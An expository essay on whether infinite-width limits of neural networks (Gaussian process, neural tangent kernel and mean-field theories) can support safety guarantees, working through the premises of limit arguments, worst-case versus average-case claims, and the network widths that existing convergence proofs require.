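# Can infinite-limit theories of neural networks support safety guarantees?

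## Infinite limits of neural networks and the form of a safety argument that uses them

Infinite-limit theories describe what an idealised, infinitely large neural network computes and how training changes it. Infinite networks are often simple enough to solve with pen and paper, unlike real ones. Some AI safety work uses these theories to show that an infinite network has a reassuring property, then argues that a real network has it too because the real network is large. Whether that inference is sound depends on what happens to a network as it grows and on the kind of safety being claimed.

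### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input holds pixel values and the output holds one score per category. In a language model, the input encodes text and the output holds a score for each possible next word or word fragment. The network computes its output using many units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

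Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, usually written θ, and f(x; θ) is the network's output for an input x. In 2021 the largest networks already had over 100 billion parameters, according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a monograph that applies the methods of theoretical physics to deep networks.

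Nobody sets these parameters by hand. Training begins with random initialisation: a computer draws every weight from a simple probability distribution, typically a bell curve centred on zero. The untrained network computes a random and useless function. A loss L(θ) then measures how far its outputs lie from the desired outputs on a set of training examples, and gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, which lists how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

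θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Theorists often replace the sequence of small steps with continuous motion, which they call gradient flow.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Training is still hard to analyze because billions of parameters change at once and each one's best direction depends on all the others. Roberts and Yaida illustrate this by writing the trained network as a Taylor series around its starting parameters. The series has infinitely many terms, all random because the starting parameters are random, and the end point of training depends on every term as well as on the data and the learning algorithm.

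### Why growth simplifies a network

Physicists faced a similar obstacle with gases. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so nobody computes their individual paths. Pressure and temperature depend only on averages over the molecules, and an average over so many terms hardly fluctuates. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, follows from a calculation with infinitely many particles, yet it describes finite amounts of real gas well. Simon and colleagues take it as the model for what limits could do in deep learning.

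Infinite-limit theories of neural networks rely on two facts from probability. First, an average of many independent random terms settles on a fixed value. The share of heads typically differs from one half by five percentage points in 100 coin tosses, but by only 0.05 points in a million. Second, a sum of N such terms, each with mean zero, stays random when divided by √N instead of N, but its distribution approaches a bell curve (a Gaussian) as N grows, whatever the distribution of the single terms. This is the central limit theorem. In a neural network, the terms come from the many units in a wide layer.

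The oldest result of this kind, shown by Radford Neal in 1994, concerns networks before training. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and random weights. Its output is a sum of N independent random contributions, one from each unit, so as N grows, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. It is completely described by its mean and its covariance function, which gives how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks by widening the layers one after another, with a fixed formula that gives each layer's covariance from that of the layer below. The paper named the Gaussian distribution over functions given by a randomly initialised network of infinite width the neural network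 Gaussian process (NNGP).

*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved under broad conditions that random deep networks converge in distribution to a Gaussian process as their width grows. Convergence in distribution means that the whole population of random networks comes to resemble the Gaussian one. This matters for safety because any single network is still one draw from that population, so two infinitely wide networks with different random weights compute different functions.

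### Three families of limits

When a network is trained, its infinite-width limit depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for how the initial weights, the scale of the output and the learning rates change as units are added.

The kernel limit came first. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that, under the rule that leads to this limit, the signal arriving at each hidden unit changes during training by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so at infinite width it does not change. The output still changes a great deal because many tiny changes add up. The network then behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, and a fixed neural tangent kernel (NTK) governs its training. The NTK is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs, and it determines how a training step on one input shifts the output on the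 other. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy regime. A network in this regime does not learn features, meaning that its hidden representations do not change. Roberts and Yaida judge the strict limit a poor model of deep networks for this reason, and they restore feature learning through finite-width corrections, a series in powers of one over the width.

In the feature-learning limit, the rule scales the final layer's contribution by 1/N instead of the kernel limit's 1/√N. The weights must then move further to produce the same change in output, which changes the hidden representations even at infinite width. For networks with one hidden layer, this is the mean-field limit, which describes the neurons collectively by an evolving probability distribution. The maximal update parameterisation (muP) extends the idea to deep networks. Atanasov and colleagues started with an image classifier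 of width 64 and widened it under both rules, holding everything else fixed. Widening raised the loss on test images under the kernel rule but lowered it under muP.

Limits in depth apply mainly to residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to a running signal. These corrections must shrink as the network gets deeper to keep the signal from blowing up. Multiplying each correction by one over the depth gives a signal that changes smoothly from layer to layer, while multiplying by one over the square root of the depth gives one that wanders like a diffusing particle. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, arrive at qualitatively different solutions under the two factors, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important to study.

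The choice of scaling also affects quite small networks. In a demonstration that Simon and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 0.1 makes its weights grow and cluster around the three directions that matter. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, though the loss still falls. So it makes little sense to ask whether a network is "close to infinite" without saying which limit is meant.

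Most uses of these limits rest on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer's solution on a grid approximates the exact solution of a differential equation. They acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that no other method can deliver. Because this is a test of performance, a network could pass it and still depart from its limit on the few inputs where a mistake is dangerous.

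### Worst-case, high-probability and average-case claims

"This system is safe" can mean several things, and results about infinite networks support some of them far more readily than others.

A worst-case claim is that the output f(x) is acceptable for every input x in a stated set S. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions, for which verification software can formally check such claims. According to the report, guarantees this strong are hard to obtain for large networks and still require assumptions about the environment.

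A high-probability claim allows exceptions, but the property must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. The probability may be over inputs, in which case the claim depends on an assumed input distribution. The workshop participants warn that such assumptions may fail in practice and that rare events can be missed. In theorems on wide networks, the probability is usually over the random initial weights. For example, *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of a sufficiently wide two-layer network shrinks exponentially. A developer who trains one network draws its initial weights only once, and if that draw is one of the exceptions, the theorem guarantees nothing about the network on any input.

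An average-case claim bounds a mean, such as the expected loss over typical inputs. Test scores are average-case claims, and so are most predictions of infinite-limit theory. Simon and colleagues say the field prefers accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

A model's average performance can be very different from its worst case. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one request in a billion. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, this adds 0.000000001 to its average loss. A test of a million random requests has about a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure, but a service that answers a billion requests a day would average one failure daily. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives another reason to care about such small probabilities, which is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs met in use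 differ from those in testing. His real concern is therefore worst-case behaviour.

The gap can also be proved within the kernel theory itself. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) study an attacker who may move each test input a small distance before the model makes its prediction. They use a kernel predictor with a slightly modified NTK, whose average squared error without an attack is known to go to zero as the training data grow. When the same predictor is trained for long enough, its error under attack grows without bound, provided the number of training points within the attacker's reach keeps increasing.

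### The limit argument and its three premises

A limit argument concludes that a real network is safe because its infinite limit has a safety property and the network is close to the limit. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. The infinite limit has the safety property.
2. The real network is near the limit, in a stated sense and by a stated amount (the closeness premise).
3. The property survives a gap of that size, measured in that sense.

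Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of such an argument in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. They consider an attacker who tampers with training data, and seek a certificate, which is a computed proof that a given prediction cannot change whatever the attacker does within a stated budget. They can compute one for an infinitely wide network because, when trained with a suitable loss, it gives the same predictions as a simpler, well-understood classifier built on the NTK. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has width h, they cite a bound of order (ln h)/√h on how far its outputs differ from those of the infinite-width network. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. They conclude that the certificate carries over to "sufficiently wide" networks with high probability.

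A worst-case claim about the limit therefore becomes a high-probability claim about the network. The third premise must also be stronger than in the infinite case, where the worst-case score only has to be on the correct side of zero. For a finite network, the score must clear zero by more than the gap. The width required depends on a constant that the expression (ln h)/√h does not specify. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to attackers who alter training labels, and accordingly describes its certificate as exact only as the width approaches infinity.

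A made-up example shows how each premise can fail while the others remain true. Suppose a network sets the rate of a drug infusion, which must never exceed 100 units an hour. Its designers know the network's infinite limit exactly and believe that the real network's output differs from it by at most 3 units an hour for any patient.

| Case | Highest rate in the limit | Believed gap | True gap | Highest rate the real network could reach |
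| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All premises hold | 95 | 3 | 3 | 98 |
| The limit is unsafe | 104 | 3 | 3 | 107 |
| The network is far from the limit | 95 | 3 | 10 | 105 |
| Safety does not survive the gap | 99 | 3 | 3 | 102 |

If the limit is unsafe, a network close enough to it is unsafe too. For example, a network within 3 units of a limit that reaches 104 must itself reach at least 101. Hou and colleagues prove that the ordinary kernel limit is fragile under small changes of input when it is trained until it fits noisy data exactly. To pass through every noisy label, the function needs sharp spikes, and an attacker can push an input onto the worst spike nearby. Stopping the training early avoids the problem, and the early-stopped predictor attains the best possible rate of error under attack. A wide network that stays close to the limit is therefore fragile or robust depending on how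 long it is trained. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, whose error under attack first fell and then rose as training went on.

In the other two failing cases, the network may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is. A mistaken belief about the gap is perhaps the most likely error, since the proofs tend to give weak bounds at realistic network sizes. The general bound that Hou and colleagues rely on is roughly inversely proportional to the twelfth root of the width, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many units per layer.

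How closeness is measured matters as much as the amount. Suppose the designers had measured the 3 units as an average over patients. One patient in a thousand could then receive 50 units more than the limit prescribes, and this would add only 0.05 to the average gap. The closeness premise would be true and the limit would peak at 95, but a patient could still receive more than the cap of 100. The average would be enough if the designers only wanted to keep the mean rate across patients below 60. If the limit's mean were 55, an average gap of 3 would guarantee an actual mean of at most 58.

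How far infinite-limit theory can support safety guarantees therefore depends on how often the closeness premise holds for networks that people train in practice, and for which limit. It also depends on which safety claims that kind of closeness would be enough to support where the premise holds.

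## The kernel limit: what is proved and how wide a network must be

The kernel limit is the natural place to look for a proved closeness premise, because some of its theorems cover finite networks and state how wide a network has to be. The argument is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

The sum runs over the neurons j, where w_j is the vector of incoming weights, a_j is the outgoing weight, and σ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts a_j and w_j but not the biases b_j. Zhu studies this network with σ = tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The initial weights are of order one at any width.

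### Many small movements

How far training moves a weight depends on the derivatives of the output. Write z_j = w_j · x + b_j for the signal arriving at neuron j. Then

∂f/∂a_j = (1/√p) σ(z_j)  and  ∂f/∂w_j = (1/√p) a_j σ′(z_j) x

Both derivatives contain the factor 1/√p, so training moves each neuron's weights by about 1/√p. This changes the output by the movement times the derivative, or about 1/p per neuron. There are p neurons, so together they change the output by an amount of order one. In a network of 10,000 neurons, each neuron moves by about 0.01 and shifts the output by about 0.0001, for a total of about 1. With a million neurons, each moves by only about 0.001, but the total is still about 1.

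Before training, the neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Gradient descent then changes every neuron in whichever direction reduces the same error, so the contributions from these changes add up.

Meanwhile, the value σ(z_j) that a neuron produces for a given input changes by only about 1/√p. These values are the network's features, and in the limit they stay fixed. The slopes σ′(z_j) and all the derivatives above also stay fixed, so the network becomes a linear function of its parameters. The error of this linear approximation also shrinks as 1/√p, since each neuron's second-order term is about (1/√p) × (1/√p)² and there are p of them. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to deep networks, where it is again exact only at infinite width.

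The claim that "the features stay fixed" needs qualifying. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) notes that the change in any single neuron vanishes, but the neurons' collective change is significant and the lower layers do contribute to learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) goes further and disputes the usual conclusion that hidden activations do not vary in infinitely wide lazy networks. In the network above, though, the change in a single neuron is of order 1/√p.

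### From a fixed kernel to kernel regression

The NTK comes from multiplying the derivatives at two inputs, x and x′, and adding up over all parameters:

K(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ_j [σ(z_j) σ(z_j′) + a_j² σ′(z_j) σ′(z_j′) (x · x′)]

The first product comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the incoming ones. K is an average over neurons, so as p grows it converges to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the random draw. It stays at that value during training because the features and slopes do not change. Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK and proved both facts for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how wide a finite network has to be.

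The kernel controls training through a short calculation. Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the residual, the network's error on training example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared residuals. Gradient flow then moves the parameters at the rate −Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j). The output at x_i changes at the rate given by the inner product of this motion with ∇f(x_i), which gives

dr/dt = −K r

where K is now the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. This equation is exact at every width. In a finite network K changes as training proceeds, and what the limit adds is that K is constant. The residual then splits into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of K, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). If the smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive,

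‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−2 λ_min t) ‖r(0)‖²

and the loss goes to zero exponentially.

If two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, the eigenvalues of K are 1.5 and 0.5. The average of the two errors decays at rate 1.5 and their difference at rate 0.5, so the network learns what the two examples have in common three times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. The gap between eigenvalues can be much larger on real data. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a second of 0.00108, so the second pattern takes about 42 times as long to learn as the first. The slowest patterns tend to be the noisiest, which is a reason to stop training early.

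Running the equation to the end gives the fully trained network's output on any input x:

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_0)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y lists the labels, f_0(x) is the untrained network's output on x, and f_0 lists its outputs on the training inputs. If the untrained network outputs zero everywhere, only k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y remains. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that involves no neural network. In the two-point example, a new input with kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 gets the prediction 0.67 y₁ + 0.27 y₂, so raising the second label by 1 raises the prediction by 0.27. The limit attracts designers of robustness certificates because they can read such effects directly from the formula.

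An untrained network's output is usually random and nonzero. Training cancels this random output on the training inputs, but some of it remains on other inputs, so two infinitely wide networks trained on the same data can still give different outputs there. Zhu removes this randomness by creating two copies of every neuron, one with an outgoing weight of +1 and the other with −1, so that the untrained network outputs exactly zero.

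### The proof for finite networks

In a finite network, the kernel starts slightly off its limiting value and then drifts during training. A convergence proof has to show that neither error prevents convergence. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) does this for two-layer ReLU networks in which only the incoming weights are trained. The kernel of such a network changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input, and a neuron whose weights barely move seldom switches.

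Zhu's machine-checked theorem follows a similar plan for tanh and trains both sets of weights. For n training inputs, let λ₀ be a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights,

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀ t/2)  at all times t.

The proof first shows that, with enough neurons, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix is at least λ₀/2 with probability 1 − δ. This matrix is an average of p/2 independent random matrices, one per pair of neurons, and a Bernstein inequality bounds the probability that such an average is far from its mean.

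A neuron's speed is at most a constant times √n ‖r(t)‖/√p. While the residual r(t) decays exponentially, this bound does too, so the total distance the neuron moves is at most of order √n ‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√p).

The bound on kernel drift follows from the bound on neuron movement. If no neuron moves far, no kernel value changes much, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/4, which is enough for the decay rate in the theorem.

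The movement bound depends on the residual decaying, the decay depends on a stable kernel, and the kernel's stability depends on the neurons moving little. A proof by contradiction avoids circularity. If the kernel did drift too far, there would be a first moment when it reached the permitted limit. Up to that moment the kernel would have been stable, so the residual would have decayed and the neurons would have moved little. The drift would then still be strictly below the limit, which is a contradiction. Informal proofs often treat this step briefly. Zhu assumed the movement bound in the first submission and derived it in the later version.

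### The explicit widths

Zhu evaluated the width conditions for small synthetic problems, with either 16 training points of 8 input numbers each or 32 points of 16 each. The permitted failure probability was 1%, and Zhu's numerical estimates of λ₀ were between 0.048 and 0.086.

| Condition | Neurons for 16 training points | Neurons for 32 training points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration of the initial kernel | 1.8 × 10⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁸ to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
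| Bounded drift during training | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

A network must meet both conditions, so the minimum width is set by the drift condition, which is the stricter of the two. With 8 inputs, each neuron has nine trainable weights, so even the smallest width in the drift row implies over 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters to fit 16 points. The largest networks of 2021 had upwards of 10¹¹ parameters.

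The required widths are so large because the proof assumes the worst case at each step. With λ₀ at 0.048, the drift must stay below λ₀/4, or 0.012. The proof bounds the drift by multiplying the largest movement of any neuron by 14, for how sharply a kernel value can respond, and by 16, for the number of training points. So no neuron may move by more than about 0.00005. The bound on movement is roughly 4,000/√p, which falls below 0.00005 only with more than 5 × 10¹⁵ neurons.

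The width required by the drift condition grows roughly as n⁴/λ₀⁴, so it rises steeply with more data. Going from 16 examples to 50,000, a modest image dataset, multiplies n⁴ by about 10¹⁴. Similar inputs also raise the required width, because they reduce the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀. If the two inputs in the earlier example had a kernel value of 0.95 with each other instead of 0.5, λ₀ would be 0.05, and each further halving of λ₀ would raise the required width 16-fold.

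The chance δ of failure from an unlucky draw of initial weights, by contrast, is a minor obstacle to a high-probability claim of this kind. The width required by Zhu's concentration condition grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from a failure chance of one in a hundred to one in a million roughly doubles that width and leaves the much larger drift condition unchanged. The dependence is stronger in the theorem of Du and colleagues, where the required width grows as 1/δ³, so making failure ten times less likely takes 1,000 times as many neurons.

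Even with 10¹⁶ neurons, a safety argument would face another difficulty, because the theorem bounds errors only on the training points. For other inputs, Zhu proves that the network stays within order 1/√p of its linear approximation, but under assumptions that Zhu has not yet connected to the main theorem. The obstacle is that the two results measure the neurons' movement differently. The main theorem uses a limit on how far each neuron moves. All p neurons might move that far together, and the second-order term could then be as large as √p. The linear approximation needs a bound on the combined movement of all neurons, measured as the square root of the summed squares, which reduces the error to order 1/√p.

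*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that a fully trained deep ReLU network of large but finite width matches kernel regression with the NTK at any given test input. The proof covers one input at a time, while a worst-case claim needs a bound on the largest gap over a whole set of inputs. The widths are again large. Even to bring the initial kernel of a network with L hidden layers within (L + 1)ε of its limit, the theorem requires a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving ε takes about 16 times the width.

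### Sufficient widths and necessary widths

All these theorems show that a network behaves like the limit if it has at least a stated width. They don't establish how narrower networks behave, and there are good reasons to think the stated widths are far larger than necessary.

One reason comes from Zhu's own calculations. The concentration step uses a crude estimate of how much the random matrices vary. Zhu replaced it with a sharper, long-known estimate and, for the same network and data, recalculated the width that keeps the initial kernel within 0.3 of its mean. For 32 training points, the required width fell from about 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000. For 16, it fell by a factor of 36 to 53. Zhu has not yet built the sharper estimate into the full theorem, and it would not help with drift, the stricter condition.

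Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, compare the widths that successive papers required for a deep ReLU network with L layers to fit n training points. Better proofs, rather than any change in the networks, lowered the requirement from n²⁶L³⁸ in a 2018 paper to n⁸L¹² in a 2019 one. Even the 2019 bound implied 10¹⁷² parameters for a 1,001-layer network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

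Noy and colleagues then reduced the width bound to n²L, but for a modified network in which a separate random mechanism fixes from the start which neurons are active for which inputs. Once trained, this network can be converted into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set. The outputs may differ on other inputs, which are the ones that matter for safety. The n²L bound may be close to the real requirement, since narrower networks failed to reach zero loss in their synthetic test.

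For two-layer ReLU classifiers, the width can be smaller still. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves that it only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples, the inverse target error and the inverse failure probability. The proof assumes that the limiting kernel separates the classes with some margin. The result guarantees a low misclassification rate, which is an average-case claim. It does not establish that the network's outputs are close to the kernel predictor's, because a classifier can get nearly all its answers right without matching those outputs.

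The figure of 10¹⁶ neurons therefore does not prove that ordinary networks are far from the kernel limit. Lee and colleagues, for example, report close agreement with the linear approximation at practical sizes. But an argument from the limit needs evidence that the network is close to it. These theorems provide none at realistic widths, so the evidence has to come from measurements on trained networks.

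### Transformers

Language models are further from what the theorems cover. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, assumes that large transformers train in the kernel regime and uses this to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as developers spend more computing power on it. The analysis requires each layer's width to be at least of order

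n³ S⁵ e^(Cd) / (ω⁶ λ⁶ δ³ D²)

where n is the number of training sequences, S their length in tokens (words or word fragments), d the dimension of the vector that represents each token, and D the number of layers. λ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue across layers, and ω is a factor that shrinks each layer's contribution.

The required width is thus exponential in the input dimension d. Yang describes C only as a small constant, so we can't calculate the required number of neurons from the condition. For d = 1,000, the exponential factor is about 22,000 if C is 0.01 and about 10⁴³ if C is 0.1.

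The other factors would make the required width impractically large anyway. Yang requires ω to shrink in proportion to 1/(D S² d^2.5), apart from logarithmic terms, so dividing by ω⁶ adds a factor of S¹². Together with the existing S⁵, this contributes a factor of 10⁵¹ for sequences of 1,000 tokens. Dividing by ω⁶ also adds a factor of D⁶, which outweighs the D² in the denominator, so if λ stays the same, the required width grows as the fourth power of the depth. This contradicts Yang's interpretation of the D² as meaning that deeper transformers can be narrower.

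Yang's theory predicts that, once data become the bottleneck, the avoidable part of the error falls as compute to the power −1/7, or about −0.143. A fit to the Pythia family of open language models gave an exponent of −0.120. This rough match is weak evidence that those models train in the kernel regime. Because it concerns average loss, it does not constrain the models' outputs on particular inputs.

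### Output scale matters as well as width

Width is not even the quantity that decides whether a network enters the kernel regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the behaviour to the scale of the model's output and gave it the name "lazy training". Their criterion has a simple reading. Suppose a model starts with an error of size E, and its output responds to its parameters with slope G. To remove the error, the parameters must move by about E/G. If the slope itself changes by H for each unit of movement, it changes by HE/G along the way. As a fraction of the original slope, that is

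κ = E H / G²

When κ is much smaller than 1, the slope hardly changes before the model fits the data, and training is lazy. Multiplying the model's output by α increases both G and H α-fold, so κ falls as 1/α, provided the untrained output is close to zero so that E stays about the same. This argument doesn't depend on the model's width or on its being a neural network.

A model with a single parameter w shows the effect. Its output is α(w² − 1), and it starts at w = 1 and is trained to output 1. With α = 1, w rises to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w rises by 41%. With α = 100, w rises only to 1.005 and the slope by 0.5%, so the model is lazy even though it has just one parameter.

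Width comes in through the parameterisation. For a two-layer network whose sum over p neurons carries a factor s(p), Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order

1/√p + 1/(p s(p))

Under the kernel rule, s(p) = 1/√p, both terms vanish as the network widens. Under the mean-field rule, s(p) = 1/p, the second term equals 1 at every width, and the network keeps learning features however wide it gets. Widening a network under the kernel rule makes it lazy because its output scale is √p times the mean-field scale, and that factor grows with width.

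This explains the 200-neuron demonstration in which Simon and colleagues obtained feature learning with an output scale α of 0.1 and lazy training with an α of 30. They multiplied the sum over neurons by α/200, so the mean-field rule corresponds to an α of 1 and the kernel rule to an α of √200, about 14. Their feature-learning network therefore had a tenth of the mean-field scale, and their lazy network had about twice the kernel-rule scale for that width.

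The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by eight. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a 2026 review, accordingly treats initialisation scale, learning rate and width as jointly determining the regime, and adds that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Chizat and colleagues had already found that a standard image classifier lost accuracy as they raised its output scale, which gives developers a reason to avoid that limit.

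How closely a network follows its linear approximation also depends on training time. Any smooth model follows it for the first few steps. For squared loss, the general bound of Chizat and colleagues on the gap grows as K²/α, where K is the number of training steps and α is the output scale. Training ten times as long requires 100 times the output scale to keep the same bound. They also prove a bound that holds for all time, but only for models with a sufficiently large output scale and enough parameters to fit any small change in the training labels. Without those conditions, a network that is close to its linear approximation early in training may no longer be close to it by the end.

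## The feature-learning limit of wide networks

The mean-field rule divides the sum over p neurons by p instead of √p, which makes the output a plain average:

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

Each derivative of the output then contains a factor 1/p. At an unchanged learning rate a very wide network would barely train, so the rule also multiplies the learning rate by p. Training now moves each neuron's weights by an amount of order one at any width, which is enough to change the neuron's feature σ(w_j · x + b_j) completely. A single neuron shifts the output by only about 1/p, but the p shifts again add up to order one.

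### A network as a distribution of neurons

The output is an average over neurons, so it doesn't depend on their order, only on the distribution of their parameters. If θ = (a, w, b) denotes the parameters of one neuron, φ(x; θ) = a σ(w · x + b) its contribution, and ρ the distribution of θ across the network, then f(x) is the mean of φ(x; θ) under ρ. In a finite network, ρ consists of p points with weight 1/p each, and in the limit it becomes a smooth density.

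Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out how ρ evolves when stochastic gradient descent reduces the average squared error, taking each step on one fresh training example. For a constant learning rate, their equation amounts to

∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ),  where  Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x)) φ(x; θ)]

Here ∇ differentiates with respect to θ, and E averages over inputs x and labels y. Equations of this form also describe a fluid that flows without gaining or losing mass. Likewise, no neuron appears or vanishes, and each one moves downhill on Ψ with velocity −2∇Ψ. Since Ψ is low where a neuron's contribution correlates strongly with the remaining error y − f(x), every neuron moves towards parameters that would cancel more of that error. This movement changes f, and therefore the error and Ψ.

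The average squared error is a convex function of ρ, so it would have no bad local minima if training could change ρ in any way. But neurons cannot jump from one place to another during training, and Mei and colleagues compare them to the particles of a gas. A cluster of neurons may have no downhill path to the region where neurons are needed, and then training gets stuck even at infinite width.

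They constructed a case where this happens. A network of 800 neurons, with an activation function that first falls and then rises, has to separate two clouds of points that have the same centre but different spreads. Training reached a low error from one scale of initial weights and a high error from another, and the equation predicted both outcomes. A limit that learns features therefore does not guarantee that the network learns the right thing, and a proof of a safety property in this limit has to specify the initialisation as well as the data.

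### What the convergence theorems assume

Mei and colleagues prove that, for any fixed training time, a finite network follows the equation as p grows and the step size shrinks. Whether the equation leads to a good solution is a separate question. The proof requires independent random initial neurons, bounded labels, training examples that never repeat, and functions φ that are bounded and vary smoothly enough with θ. Requiring φ to be bounded excludes ReLU networks and, strictly speaking, networks whose outgoing weights can grow without limit.

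On the second question, their general theorem covers only a version of training that adds random noise to the weights and shrinks them slightly at every step. The noise lets neurons escape where they would otherwise get stuck. The density then settles into a unique final state that is close to optimal. The number of steps this takes doesn't depend on the width, but it can grow exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron.

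Several groups arrived at the same limit in 2018, including Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, and Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) reports that Chizat and Bach proved that, under suitable conditions, training without noise reaches a global minimum at infinite width. The result concerns the limit of infinite training time, so a developer can't use it to determine how long to train.

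### How the error grows during training

At the start of training, a network of p randomly drawn neurons differs from the limit by a squared error of about 1/p, as one would expect from averaging p independent samples. Training can magnify this difference. If a neuron is slightly out of place, it feels a slightly different slope, and this can push it further out of place. A standard estimate assumes that such feedback operates at full strength throughout. For a training time T, the bound of Mei and colleagues on the gap in average loss is, up to logarithmic terms and with a small enough step size, of order

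e^(CT) √(D/p)

where D is the number of parameters per neuron and C a constant that depends on the assumptions. The bound is useful only while T stays below roughly ln(p)/(2C). For a million neurons that is about 7/C, and squaring the width to a million million only doubles it. Mei and colleagues don't expect a better bound in general, because their assumptions allow cases in which training really is unstable.

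The title of *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) refers to this barrier. In physics, "propagation of chaos" means that particles that start out independent stay nearly so. The paper notes that most earlier results give no usable bound at a finite width. The one exception it identifies for longer training times concerns a special architecture and a symmetric target.

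Glasgow and Bruna have since proved a bound that holds for all time. They track the distance between each real neuron and its infinite-width counterpart. The curvature of the landscape Ψ can increase this distance, while the interaction between neurons tends to shrink it. The curvature is proportional to the remaining error, so its effect weakens as the network learns. The bound therefore depends on the integral of √L(t) over all of training, where L(t) is the infinite-width network's excess loss (its loss minus the lowest achievable loss). If L(t) falls as 1/t³, the integral from t = 1 onwards is 2. If L(t) falls only as 1/t, the integral is infinite and the proof fails.

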